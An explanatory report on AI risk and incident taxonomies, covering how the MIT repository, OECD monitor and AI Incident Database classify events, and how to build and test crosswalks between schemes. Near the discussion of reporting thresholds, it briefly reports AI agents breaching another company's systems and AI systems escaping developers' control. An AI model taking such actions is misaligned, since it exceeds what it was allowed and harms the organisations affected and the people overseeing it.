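# Mapping AI risk taxonomies and measuring how reliably people apply them

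## What AI risk taxonomies classify, and why they are compared

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories, often arranged in levels, for sorting the risks, harms or incidents connected with artificial intelligence. A top-level category might be privacy and security, with leaks of personal data and attacks on AI systems beneath it. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, drew on 74 such taxonomies and found that researchers, policymakers and companies use the same word for different problems and have more than one name for the same problem.

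Anyone who wants to compare two taxonomies, or to add up data sorted under both, needs a crosswalk, which is a table that shows how each category in one taxonomy corresponds to the other. A coder is a person or language model that assigns categories to items, and a codebook is the set of written definitions, decision rules and examples that coders follow. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot in which two reviewers each read the reports on ten incidents and classified them under five taxonomies. The reviewers and the project's language models were both coders, and the same written instructions served as their codebook. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer for each rating, called a consensus label.

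### Risks, hazards, incidents and harms

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) treat risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. They define a hazard as an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, and an incident as one in which it did, directly or indirectly. Harm means injury to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. One incident can cause several harms, and a taxonomy can list a risk for years without any corresponding incident.

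These definitions are open to more interpretation than they seem. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health. They place damage to a person's reputation under rights, but damage to a company's reputation under property. Election interference may count as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that treat elections as infrastructure, and as harm to communities in countries that don't.

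Sources also draw the line between a hazard and an incident differently, especially for near misses. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm "or near harm" event, which includes near misses. One of their examples is a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. Editors of that database would record this as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the editors would usually not count even a near harm, because the built-in safeguard worked. Two totals of "AI incidents" may therefore count different things even before the incidents are sorted into categories.

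### The main collections

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported AI failures and misuse. Its founders modeled it on the transport sector's accident records. Editors attach news articles, court filings and other reports to a numbered incident, so ten articles about one event count as one incident. Atherton and McGregor stress that the database records allegations and does not adjudicate them. The database's *List of taxonomies* shows three schemes in use on the same archive. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies harms of interest to public policy. A second, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the technical causes of an incident. The third comes from MIT.

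AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a similar but broader scope. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open public resource. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains more than 2,200 incidents and has a harm taxonomy of 9 top-level categories and 69 sub-categories.

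The OECD's monitor works automatically and on a much larger scale. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. In early November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,712 entries. That figure includes hazards, so comparing it with AIAAIC's 2,200 doesn't show that the OECD has found eight times as much harm.

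The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks that appear in documents, rather than events. The 2026 version holds 1,725 risks, which Slattery and colleagues extracted from the 74 frameworks and sorted using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* divides into 24 subdomains.

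A related project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses language models to apply both taxonomies to the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Categories written for risks do not always suit incidents. An earlier version of the tracker classified only 2% of incidents as pre-deployment. This is expected, because systems rarely make the news before they are deployed, but it means that the timing category does almost nothing to distinguish one incident from another.

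Two schemes outside this group also matter. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sorts AI systems by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. It prohibits the practices at the top level and imposes duties such as risk management and technical documentation on systems at the level below, called high-risk. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the World Health Organization's periodically revised scheme for classifying causes of death and illness. Health statisticians have had far longer than anyone in AI to learn how changing the categories affects the trends measured with them.

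### One false alarm and its codes

Baltimore County's public schools run a gun-detection program made by Omnilert on images from 7,000 school cameras. On the evening of October 20, 2025, the program flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School who had just finished a bag of chips. The Baltimore Banner reconstructed what happened next. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, thought it showed a gun, and forwarded it. The school system's security department confirmed that there was no weapon and canceled the alert. The principal did not know it had been canceled and alerted the school resource officer, who alerted the county police. Officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him, searched him and found the chip bag.

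This event is Incident 1250 in the AI Incident Database, where a program assigned the MIT categories. The OECD's monitor also lists it, as *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025). Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it as a worked case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, which they gathered from the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The table shows their codes alongside two others that a coder might consider.

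| Scheme | What it sorts by | Code for the false alarm | Origin of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT domain taxonomy | Area of risk | Lack of capability or robustness | Assigned by a program |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Area of risk | Unequal performance across groups | Conceivable, with weak support |
| Child-incident scheme | Harm to the individual child | Loss of rights and freedoms | Assigned by researchers |
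| OECD monitor | Type of harm | Psychological; human or fundamental rights | Assigned by a language model |
| EU AI Act levels | Legal status of the system | High-risk | Conceivable, depending on the law's list of uses |

The robustness code fits well because MIT's definition covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions, and Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's coloration and the way the student held it. The company and the school district both maintained that the technology had worked as intended. Jiao and colleagues also name a robustness failure as the primary cause, but they code the harm separately, as loss of rights and freedoms. They rejected physical harm because the student suffered no bodily injury and the police had deprived him of his liberty.

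Unequal performance across groups has the weakest support of the five categories. MIT's definition requires that a system's accuracy depend on group membership. The student is Black, and an opinion piece in Education Week (2025) connected the case with the higher error rates of facial recognition on people with darker skin, but that is evidence about a different technology. One false alarm cannot establish that this detector makes more mistakes with one group than with another, so a coder who keeps to the reports should not apply the category. A coder with a broader notion of discrimination could plausibly apply it.

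The high-risk code is hard to apply for a different reason. "High-risk" is a legal term in the Act, and whether it covers a gun detector in a school depends on the Act's classification rules and its list of high-risk uses, even if a detector whose alerts can bring armed police sounds high-risk in the ordinary sense. The Act does not govern a school in Maryland, so the code can only be hypothetical. It also describes the system and its purpose rather than the event, so the detector would have had the same risk level on an evening when it made no mistake.

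### Different schemes and different coders

That table combines two problems. One is that the schemes differ. "Robustness failure" names a cause and "loss of liberty" names an effect, so they can both be right. A crosswalk could connect them only loosely, because robustness failures lead to many kinds of harm and people lose their liberty for many reasons. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, the AI Incident Database's 2021 announcement, acknowledged that reasonable parties will have good grounds for classifying an incident differently, and the database has supported several taxonomies side by side ever since.

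Coders can also disagree when they use the same scheme. Under MIT's causal taxonomy, coders must choose who or what caused the risk, and the entry for Incident 1250 lists "AI". A coder who had read the Banner's account, in which the alert was canceled but the principal wasn't told, could defend "human" just as well. The OECD's entry includes an article with a headline about an official blaming human error, not the detection system. The facts that coders start from also vary. Jiao and colleagues list the lack of a human confirmation step before the armed response as a contributing failure. In the Banner's account, people reviewed the image twice and the second review cleared the student, but the clearance never reached the principal.

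Even a single coder can be inconsistent. The OECD's language model labeled more than thirty articles about the false alarm and repeatedly classified the event as an AI incident, but its explanations of the harm differed. For one article, it described the harm as distress and a violation of rights, "not physical injury". For another, it cited physical restraint, and for several it added harm to the community. For an article from the American Civil Liberties Union, it cited injury and a "racially charged police response". These differences would barely affect a count of incidents, but they might affect a count by type of harm, depending on which articles the model read when it filled in that field.

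It is useful to separate differences between taxonomies from disagreements between coders because the two problems need different fixes. If two taxonomies differ, someone has to work out how their categories correspond, or decide that they don't. Disagreements between coders call for clearer instructions and a measure of how often independent coders agree. If a team maps one taxonomy onto another using labels that a second coder would not have assigned, the mapping will connect two sets of unreliable data.

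### Who uses the counts

The OECD built its monitor to give policymakers evidence. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, to track which are gaining or losing media coverage. Figures from MIT's tracker have appeared in the 2026 World Disasters Report and in Time magazine. AIAAIC's users include researchers, teachers, journalists, policymakers and industry experts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that incident reports have already helped companies and regulators in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power to identify recurring risks and improve their practices.

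Some of these uses depend heavily on how accurately the categories are applied. The earlier version of MIT's tracker classed 3% of reported incidents as unacceptable under the EU AI Act, and therefore prohibited, and 35% as high-risk. A legislator could conclude that the Act's strictest rules reach nearly two in five reported incidents, but that holds only if the coder applied the legal categories roughly as a court would. The case of the gun detector suggests that this is hard to do from a handful of news reports.

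Jiao and colleagues also base practical advice on their counts. In their data, harm to children occurs more often alongside failures of deployment, governance and misuse than alongside defects in the model, so they recommend measures such as age checks, consent verification and audits in addition to content filtering. They treat the findings on failures as provisional because their coders agreed less about failures than about harms. A company that followed the advice would still be moving money from one kind of safety work to another based on how those coders had classified the cases.

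The false alarm at Kenwood shows the same dependence in a single case. Classifying it as a robustness failure suggests a need for a better detector, while classifying it as a loss of liberty draws attention to the procedure that led from an alert to drawn guns. Jiao and colleagues attribute the severity of the event to that procedure. Charles County, another Maryland district, uses the same product but sends possible-weapon alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. A regulator working from a tally of robustness failures would have little reason to ask who receives the alerts.

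## Deciding whether to merge taxonomies, map them or keep them apart

A team that wants to combine data sorted under several taxonomies has four broad strategies. It can merge the taxonomies into one new scheme and re-sort everything. It can pick one scheme as a hub and map the others to it. It can map the taxonomies to one another pair by pair. Or it can leave the taxonomies alone and persuade the people who collect reports to record a few of the same fields, such as the type of harm. All four are forms of harmonization, meaning any method that makes data sorted under different schemes comparable. Sometimes a team should not harmonize at all and should publish each count separately.

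Mapping n schemes directly to one another takes n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks, one for each pair. Mapping them all to a hub takes only n, or n − 1 if one of the schemes serves as the hub. With three schemes, the two methods take about the same amount of work, but the gap grows quickly as more schemes are added.

| Strategy | Maps needed for n schemes | For 5 schemes | For 74 schemes | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
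| Merge into one new scheme | n (each scheme re-sorted once) | 5 | 74 | Distinctions that the new scheme doesn't make |
| Map each scheme to a hub | n | 5 | 74 | Distinctions that the hub doesn't make, plus errors from mapping twice |
| Map pairs directly | n(n − 1)/2 | 10 | 2,701 | Little detail, but upkeep soon becomes impractical |
| Share reporting fields | None, if every collector uses them | 0 | 0 | Everything outside the shared fields, and most past reports |

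MIT's pilot included five taxonomies, while its repository has 74 frameworks. This difference in scale also affects maintenance. If someone revises one of the 74 frameworks, a team that maps every pair directly has 73 crosswalks to check, while a team that maps each framework to a central hub has one. If the hub changes, the team has to check all of its links.

A hub saves work but loses detail. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe a hub that the auditing company Eticas built, with 70 subcategories and mappings to 18 outside frameworks. In their worked example, they match the leaking of personally identifiable information to seven frameworks. They rate four of the matches as exact, including the one to MIT's privacy subdomain, and two as close. They rate the match to an EU AI Act article on confidentiality attacks as narrow.

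The exact match with MIT looks too generous, because MIT's subdomain also covers systems that correctly infer private facts about people. A system can infer that someone is ill without leaking anything, and inference is not among the three ways Galdon Clavell and colleagues say the leak can happen. An analyst who went from MIT's data to the hub and then to the AI Act would carry over the inference cases under the wrong label. With a direct map, the analyst would at least have to read MIT's definition next to the Act's. Eticas has since broadened and renamed the category, a change that would require a team to recheck every link.

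### How the MIT repository merged 74 frameworks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the main example of merging taxonomies. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for frameworks that classify AI risks. They also added papers found through citations and expert advice, for a total of 17,288 unique records. Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from the screeners' choices and ranks the remaining records by likely relevance. Their stopping rules included reaching 50 irrelevant records in a row, and they left 9,343 records unscreened.

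The program's first run nearly missed one of four papers that Slattery and colleagues already considered essential, ranking it several thousand places down. When they switched to a different model, the paper came up within the first two records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, and experts' recommendations later brought the total to 74. They excluded frameworks in languages other than English and those limited to one sector, location or category of risk, so the merged scheme reflects broad, English-language lists. They suggest that people in a narrow field such as medical diagnostics may be better off with a specialized taxonomy.

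Slattery and colleagues built their categories using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers who use it choose the published framework that best suits their purpose, sort their material into it, look at what doesn't fit, and revise the categories until they can place everything relevant. This is faster than deriving categories from scratch, but the starting framework affects what the researchers notice. Slattery and colleagues tried to limit that effect by coding each risk as its source had worded it.

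For the domain taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious uses. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems themselves, security vulnerabilities, competition between developers, and weak governance. Slattery and colleagues fitted some of these into the existing areas and added a seventh domain for system safety, failures and limitations. In their April 2025 preprint, the seventh domain holds 26% of the risks, more than any of the other six. If they had mapped every risk to the original six areas, much of this material would not have fitted well.

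The causal taxonomy began with a 2016 scheme by Yampolskiy that classifies how AI could become dangerous. It records whether the danger arises before or after deployment, and whether its cause is deliberate action, a mistake, the environment or the AI system itself. After three rounds of revision, the team had separate fields for entity, intent and timing, in effect splitting Yampolskiy's list of causes into who or what caused the risk and whether it was intentional.

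### Why causes and domains stayed apart

Slattery and colleagues wanted one common frame of reference but ended up with two taxonomies. In the preprint, they attribute this to a difference in level, because broad categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" and narrower ones such as "Noisy Training Data" did not map to each other. In the journal version, they describe the difference as one between antecedents and outcomes.

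The second explanation matters more to anyone planning a merger. If two schemes differ only in level, a team can nest the narrow categories under the broad ones. That doesn't work for causes and outcomes, because a leak of personal data can be caused by a person or a system, on purpose or by accident, before or after deployment. A merged taxonomy would have to repeat each of the 24 subdomains under every combination of causes. With two options for each of the three causal fields, that makes 8 combinations and 192 categories. Including the "Other" option in each field raises the total to 648, while two separate taxonomies hold the same information with 33 labels.

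The separation is incomplete in practice. The domain taxonomy is supposed to cover hazards and harms, but it also includes "competitive dynamics", "governance failure" and "lack of capability or robustness", which are sources of harm. This is why the domain code for the Kenwood false alarm describes a cause rather than a harm.

### How the MIT team sorted the risks

Slattery and colleagues checked how they sorted the risks less thoroughly than how they found them. Three authors did the coding, with a single reviewer coding each risk and discussing it with the others "where relevant". The reviewer put each risk in the one domain they considered most relevant, although the team acknowledges that the domains overlap. AI-written disinformation, for instance, fits both misinformation and malicious use.

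The causal taxonomy had a different rule for overlaps. The reviewer coded a risk as "Other" if it spanned more than one level of a field, such as both before and after deployment, or if it had no clear level. The data therefore don't record overlaps between domains, and they don't distinguish overlaps between causes from unclear cases. "Other" accounts for 21% of the coded risks under entity and 25% under timing.

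The 2026 journal version keeps both rules and the single reviewer but changes the definition of "Other" under entity. The category used to cover risks with some other or ambiguous cause, and now explicitly includes those that arise from the interaction of humans and AI. The new wording is better, but the category still combines risks with a joint cause and risks that their source described vaguely. Under the new definition, anyone coding the Kenwood false alarm could also defend choosing "Other" instead of "AI" or "human".

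Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether people outside their team would sort risks the same way, and that coding everything twice would have reduced the risk of bias and error. In a trial for the literature search, two people independently screened the same 23 articles and agreed on 21, but the team published no comparable figure for the categories, which are the part that other projects reuse.

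The repository is still very useful as an inventory. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a company that used a typical one as a checklist would overlook two-thirds of them. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from interactions between several AI systems. The repository is weaker as evidence that two frameworks define "risk" the same way. In the April 2025 version, Slattery and colleagues found an explicit definition of risk in 8 of 65 documents. The definitions ranged from the effect of uncertainty on objectives to a product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, but the merged database puts risks from all 65 documents in the same categories.

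A merged taxonomy also needs continual updating. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025), the project has issued four versions since August 2024, adding 13 frameworks in the second and 9 in each of the next two. The preprint described screening about every three months, but in the journal version the team plans two review cycles a year. The team has promised to mark the repository as a static archive if the updates stop. The merger did not retire any of the older schemes, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues introduce another taxonomy while citing the figure of 74 as evidence of fragmentation.

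### Differences that no crosswalk removes

Even careful mapping wouldn't remove the differences between some schemes. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) compares three documents that companies often try to satisfy at the same time. The EU AI Act is binding law, while the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization, and companies can be certified under it. Many published crosswalks match the clauses of one document to the articles of another, and Dhiman argues that this makes the three look interchangeable when they aren't.

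Frameworks can differ in legal force. An ISO certificate shows that a company manages its AI in the way the standard requires, but not that any particular system meets the Act's requirements. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially adopted "harmonized" standard is presumed to comply with the law. Until those standards exist, Dhiman considers it a category error to treat the certificate as proof of compliance. The difference in legal force also limits what a hub can do. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that mapping a risk once "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". The qualifier "at the conceptual level" is important, because a test that finds no leaks may be relevant to the Act but can't settle a legal question.

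The documents also address different parties. The Act places duties on providers, deployers, importers and distributors of specific systems, the ISO standard addresses the organization as a whole, and NIST's framework covers managing risk over a system's life. A row in a crosswalk may therefore match a company-wide policy to a duty that concerns one product, and a company can have the policy but still fail to meet the duty.

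The deepest disagreement is over what counts as risk. Under the Act, a system is high-risk largely because its intended purpose appears on a list. NIST asks organizations to measure risk in context. One of Dhiman's examples is a program that sorts medical scans so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. The program is legally high-risk as part of a medical device, but an organization using NIST's framework could still find that little risk remains, because a radiologist makes the final decision. Averaging the two verdicts would give something like "medium risk", which is neither the system's legal status nor the result of any measurement. Dhiman advises recording every verdict separately.

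Companies can, however, reuse the same evidence to reach the different verdicts. In Dhiman's other example, a bank with a credit-scoring system uses the same bias evaluations, decision logs and impact assessment for all three documents. He proposes eight areas of governance, such as data quality and human oversight, under which a company could file this material once. The proposal is conceptual and comes from a single author, and no organization has tested whether it saves work. His argument against treating the three documents as equivalent doesn't need such a test, because it is based on what the documents require. In incident data, a legal risk level and a measured one therefore belong in separate columns.

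### The OECD's shared reporting fields

Most of the mapping is unnecessary if incident reports use the same fields from the start. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's set of shared fields. Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database. They kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the sources, and they call these ten the "minimum common denominator". They chose the other 19 to fill gaps.

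| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date; country; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | Severity; harm type | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | None | Affected groups; effects on rights; related OECD principles |
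| Economic context | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | None | Link to training data |
| AI model | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several systems |
| Task and output | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce; further details |

The choice of mandatory fields is surprising. A report can be complete without a date or a country, so an analyst who used only the mandatory fields could count incidents by type of harm but could not plot them by date of occurrence or compare countries. Affected groups, sector and country are all optional, even though Perset and colleagues give them as examples of the criteria that most sources already share. Keeping the form short should bring in more reports, but it makes them harder to aggregate later.

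The form solves one problem that MIT's causal taxonomy creates, because it lets the reporter choose more than one answer when asked how the AI system relates to the incident. The answers include "contributing factor" and "human error", and someone reporting the Kenwood false alarm could select both. But the reporter still has to judge whether it was an "incident" or a "serious incident", and two reporters could fill in the same form differently.

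Adoption has been partial so far. The OECD's register of AI policies lists the framework as active and non-binding, and Perset and colleagues only encourage national authorities to test it. The most important potential user is the EU, whose AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission seeks alignment with the OECD's framework and monitor in its draft guidance on that duty. The Commission expected the rules to apply from August 2026, but Dhiman reports that the EU has since postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These developments don't show that any national regulator is collecting the 29 fields.

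Even the OECD's own monitor follows the framework only in part. Its search page has filters for harm type, affected groups, business function, task and autonomy that closely match the framework's answers. But it divides physical harm into death and injury, and it lists industries such as "Robots, sensors, and IT hardware" where the framework calls for a standard international classification of economic activities. Anyone who combined reports submitted on the form with the monitor's entries would need a small crosswalk between them. Perset and colleagues also planned to let the public submit reports through the monitor, but the OECD still describes it as an automated monitor of media coverage, in beta.

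Regulators who agree on the fields in a report must also decide which events have to be reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Even if both regulators had used the same form, their incident totals would have differed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that when AI systems escape their developers' control, companies largely decide for themselves what to report and when.

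### One scheme or several

The best argument for keeping several taxonomies is that people sort incidents for different reasons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven design choices for reporting systems from a literature review and applies them to nine cases from safety-critical industries. The choices include the policy goal, who submits reports, whether harm must already have occurred, and what happens after a report arrives. It makes sense for categories to depend on these choices. A regulator considering a penalty needs to know which duty a company broke. A system for learning from near misses needs to record which safeguard worked, and there may be no harm to classify.

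Auditors need even finer distinctions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published test results for an early version of GPT-4, which revealed email addresses from its input in 51% of trials after seeing one example of such a leak. They rate the severity of this as 4 out of 5. If the model had recalled the addresses from its training data at the same rate, they would rate it 5. Leaks from input score lower because people who enter data themselves have some awareness that they are exposing it. A policymaker counting privacy incidents can ignore this distinction, but an auditor using a merged taxonomy that omitted it would grade systems wrongly.

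Nobody can total incidents across reports that have no categories in common. A joint US and EU roadmap, quoted by Slattery and colleagues, calls shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for making trustworthy AI workable across borders. Perset and colleagues add that countries should agree on fields before they set up their reporting systems, because aligning them afterward would be costly. These are good reasons to share a few fields, but weaker reasons to adopt a single taxonomy. Auditors can use categories as detailed as their work requires, provided that each report also includes a date, a country and a type of harm that others can count.

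A team that has yet to collect its reports will find shared fields the easiest option, and it should make the date and country mandatory. A team with existing data under two or three schemes and one question to answer is usually better off with a direct map, which loses the least information. A hub makes sense when there are many schemes and the comparison will be repeated, as long as the hub draws the distinctions that the comparison needs. Merging suits people who want to know which risks a framework has missed. When schemes differ as the AI Act and NIST's framework do, a team should keep their verdicts separate.

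All these choices are easier to reverse if the team keeps the original text and codes. Slattery and colleagues preserved the sources' own wording for their 1,725 risks, so a later team that dislikes the single-domain rule can reclassify the risks. If they had kept only their own codes, that team would have to go back to the 74 documents.

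## Building and testing a map between two taxonomies

Most maps between taxonomies are two-column spreadsheets in which each row pairs a category from one scheme with a category from the other. They are quick to make but easy to misread, because the rows don't record how the two categories are related. In *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) give the example of a row that pairs "limb" in a database of human anatomy with "limb" in one that covers many species. A researcher who relied on that row to pool data could count findings about mice as findings about people.

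Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) make the same complaint about cybersecurity in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), which describes how NIST maps its own security and privacy publications to other people's. They use the term "concept crosswalk" for a map that records only that two items are related in some way. A published crosswalk may therefore contain much less information than an analyst needs to add up incidents.

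### Drafting the map

The mapper should first write down what the map is for. Scarfone and colleagues ask for the intended users, the reason for the map, the types of concept it links, its direction and how exhaustive it will be. They advise against exhaustive maps in most cases, because weak links make the strong ones harder to find. This advice suits a map for looking up guidance, but a map for counting incidents has to account for every category. If a category has no good match and nobody lists it, its incidents will drop out of the total.

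Next, the mapper chooses one version of each taxonomy and saves a copy of its definitions, because taxonomies can change. Golpayegani and colleagues built a vocabulary of AI risks during the negotiations over the EU AI Act and worked through seven versions of the text, from the proposal of April 2021 to the final law of July 2024. Lawmakers changed the list of high-risk uses during that time, and the vocabulary still includes some purposes that the final list dropped. Anyone who assumed that every purpose in the vocabulary was on the current list would misclassify some systems.

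The mapper then compares definitions instead of names. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish three grounds for comparison: wording, meaning, and what happens when someone carries out the two items. Their example is a sentence about managing identities and credentials that appears in two NIST frameworks, almost unchanged except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two items overlap in wording, because each contains a word the other lacks. They are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people, but if "users" covers only some of the "individuals", one item is a subset of the other.

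Mapping incident categories depends on what they mean, and the easiest way to compare their meanings is to apply their definitions to real incidents. A mapper can pick several cases, including some that are hard to classify, and check whether each category would include them. If even one case clearly fits only one of the two categories, the categories are not equal.

The mapper then assigns each pair one of six relations: equal, broader, narrower, overlapping, related or none. Two categories overlap if some incidents belong to both and each also has incidents of its own. They are related if they are connected but sort incidents by different things, as when one names a cause and the other its effect. The mapper writes a sentence explaining the choice and adds their name, the date and their level of confidence.

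Finally, a second person maps the same categories. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a representative sample early. This reduces the effect of one person's bias and can expose a badly chosen purpose before the mapper has done most of the work. But a reviewer who has seen the first answer may simply accept it. For a map that will support published counts, the second person should work from the same definitions without seeing the first set of relations. The two can then discuss where their relations differ, and the team should keep both original sets alongside the agreed one.

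NIST lists maps, which it calls crosswalks, for its AI Risk Management Framework. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a listed crosswalk must link the framework to a free online resource, reflect the framework's contents accurately and contain no advertising. NIST staff check submissions against these conditions, which do not require a stated relation for each row or a second mapper.

### Vocabularies for the relations

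Mappers can use existing labels. Scarfone and colleagues provide five relations from set theory. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, provides another set in the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a machine-readable format for publishing thesauri and classification schemes. The table matches the two vocabularies to the six plain relations and shows what an analyst can infer from each relation when both taxonomies apply to the same incidents.

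| Relation of A to B | NIST IR 8477 | SKOS | What A's count implies about B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | exactMatch | The counts should be the same |
| B is broader | Subset of | broadMatch | A's count is a minimum for B |
| B is narrower | Superset of | narrowMatch | A's count is a maximum for B |
| Overlapping | Intersects with | No direct equivalent; closeMatch if the two are very similar | Little without a sample coded both ways |
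| Related | No set relation | relatedMatch | Nothing |
| None | No relationship | No label | Nothing |

SKOS labels are easy to read backwards. "A broadMatch B" means that B is the broader category.

A more serious difficulty is that W3C designed the SKOS matches for finding documents. The *SKOS Reference* defines a close match as two concepts similar enough to use interchangeably "in some information retrieval applications". An exact match requires a high degree of confidence that they are interchangeable across a wide range of such applications. Someone searching a library can tolerate a few irrelevant results, but when an analyst adds up incidents, every wrongly matched one goes into the total. A team that counts incidents should therefore use NIST's set relations for its own decisions and add the SKOS label for people who want to load the map into other software.

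SSSOM, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, is a table format for the full record of a mapping. It usually takes its relations from SKOS and adds columns for who made each match, how, when and with what confidence. The sample file in Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* links a food company's product list to a public food vocabulary. It maps "braeburn" to the broader term "apple (whole)". It also maps the company's "apple" to "apple (whole)" as an exact match, with a confidence of 0.95 and a comment that another entry would have covered sliced apples. The comment helps anyone who later wonders why sliced apples are missing.

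In the current version of the standard, each row must state the relation and a justification for it. Author, reviewer, confidence, date and the versions of both sources are optional, so a file can meet the standard without showing which edition of a taxonomy someone mapped. Because AI taxonomies change often, a team working with them should make the version columns mandatory. The reviewer column is for people who "reviewed and confirmed" a match, which is different from mapping it independently, so the second mapper's answers need their own rows.

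SSSOM also lets a mapper record that a match failed, either by negating a relation or by entering "no term found" for a category without a counterpart. Matentzoglu and colleagues point out that without such a record, a missing row can mean either that someone rejected the match or that nobody considered it.

Software can also propose matches, and SSSOM has columns for the tool and its version. Many automated matches rely on similar names, which is the mistake in the limb example. A language model that reads the definitions may avoid that mistake, but a team should treat its matches as drafts and test them as it would a person's. The team should also keep the confidence scores because, as Matentzoglu and colleagues note, users need them to filter out weak automated matches.

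### Why close matches do not chain

If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but the same inference does not hold for close matches. The mistake is especially easy to make when mapping through a hub. In an invented example, category A contains incidents 1 to 100, B contains 21 to 120, and C contains 41 to 140. A and B share 80 incidents, as do B and C, and most people would accept both pairs as close matches. But A and C share only 60, and if each further category is shifted by another 20 incidents, A shares none with the category five steps away.

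In SKOS, only exact matches carry through a chain, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. W3C says it excluded close matches from this rule to avoid "compound errors" when people combine more than two schemes. Broad matches do not carry through a chain either, and SKOS does not combine an exact match and a broad match into a new broad match.

The tools for SSSOM are less strict. Mapping Commons' *Applying Chaining Rules* treats broad and narrow matches as chainable and calls this a reasonable default that will "nearly always hold true". The logic is sound for sets, since if every incident in A belongs to B and every incident in B belongs to C, then every incident in A belongs to C. But if a mapper chose "broader" because B seemed more general, without checking that B covers all of A, the software may be reasoning from a false premise.

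A team that chains its matches should label the results. Mapping Commons has one justification for matches that software derived by chaining and another for matches it derived by reversing an existing match. An analyst can then leave these matches out or check them against the definitions before using them.

### The hallucination links in IBM's Risk Atlas

IBM has built one of the most developed collections of links between AI risk taxonomies. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin et al., 2025) presents IBM's taxonomy and Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that store the links in SSSOM files. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair et al., 2026) describes the tools' main use, in which a company enters a planned application of AI and the system estimates the relevant risks and suggests ways to reduce them. IBM has since renamed the tools AI Atlas Nexus. IBM's *Concepts* lists NIST's framework,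 the MIT repository and several other schemes among the sources the collection covers.

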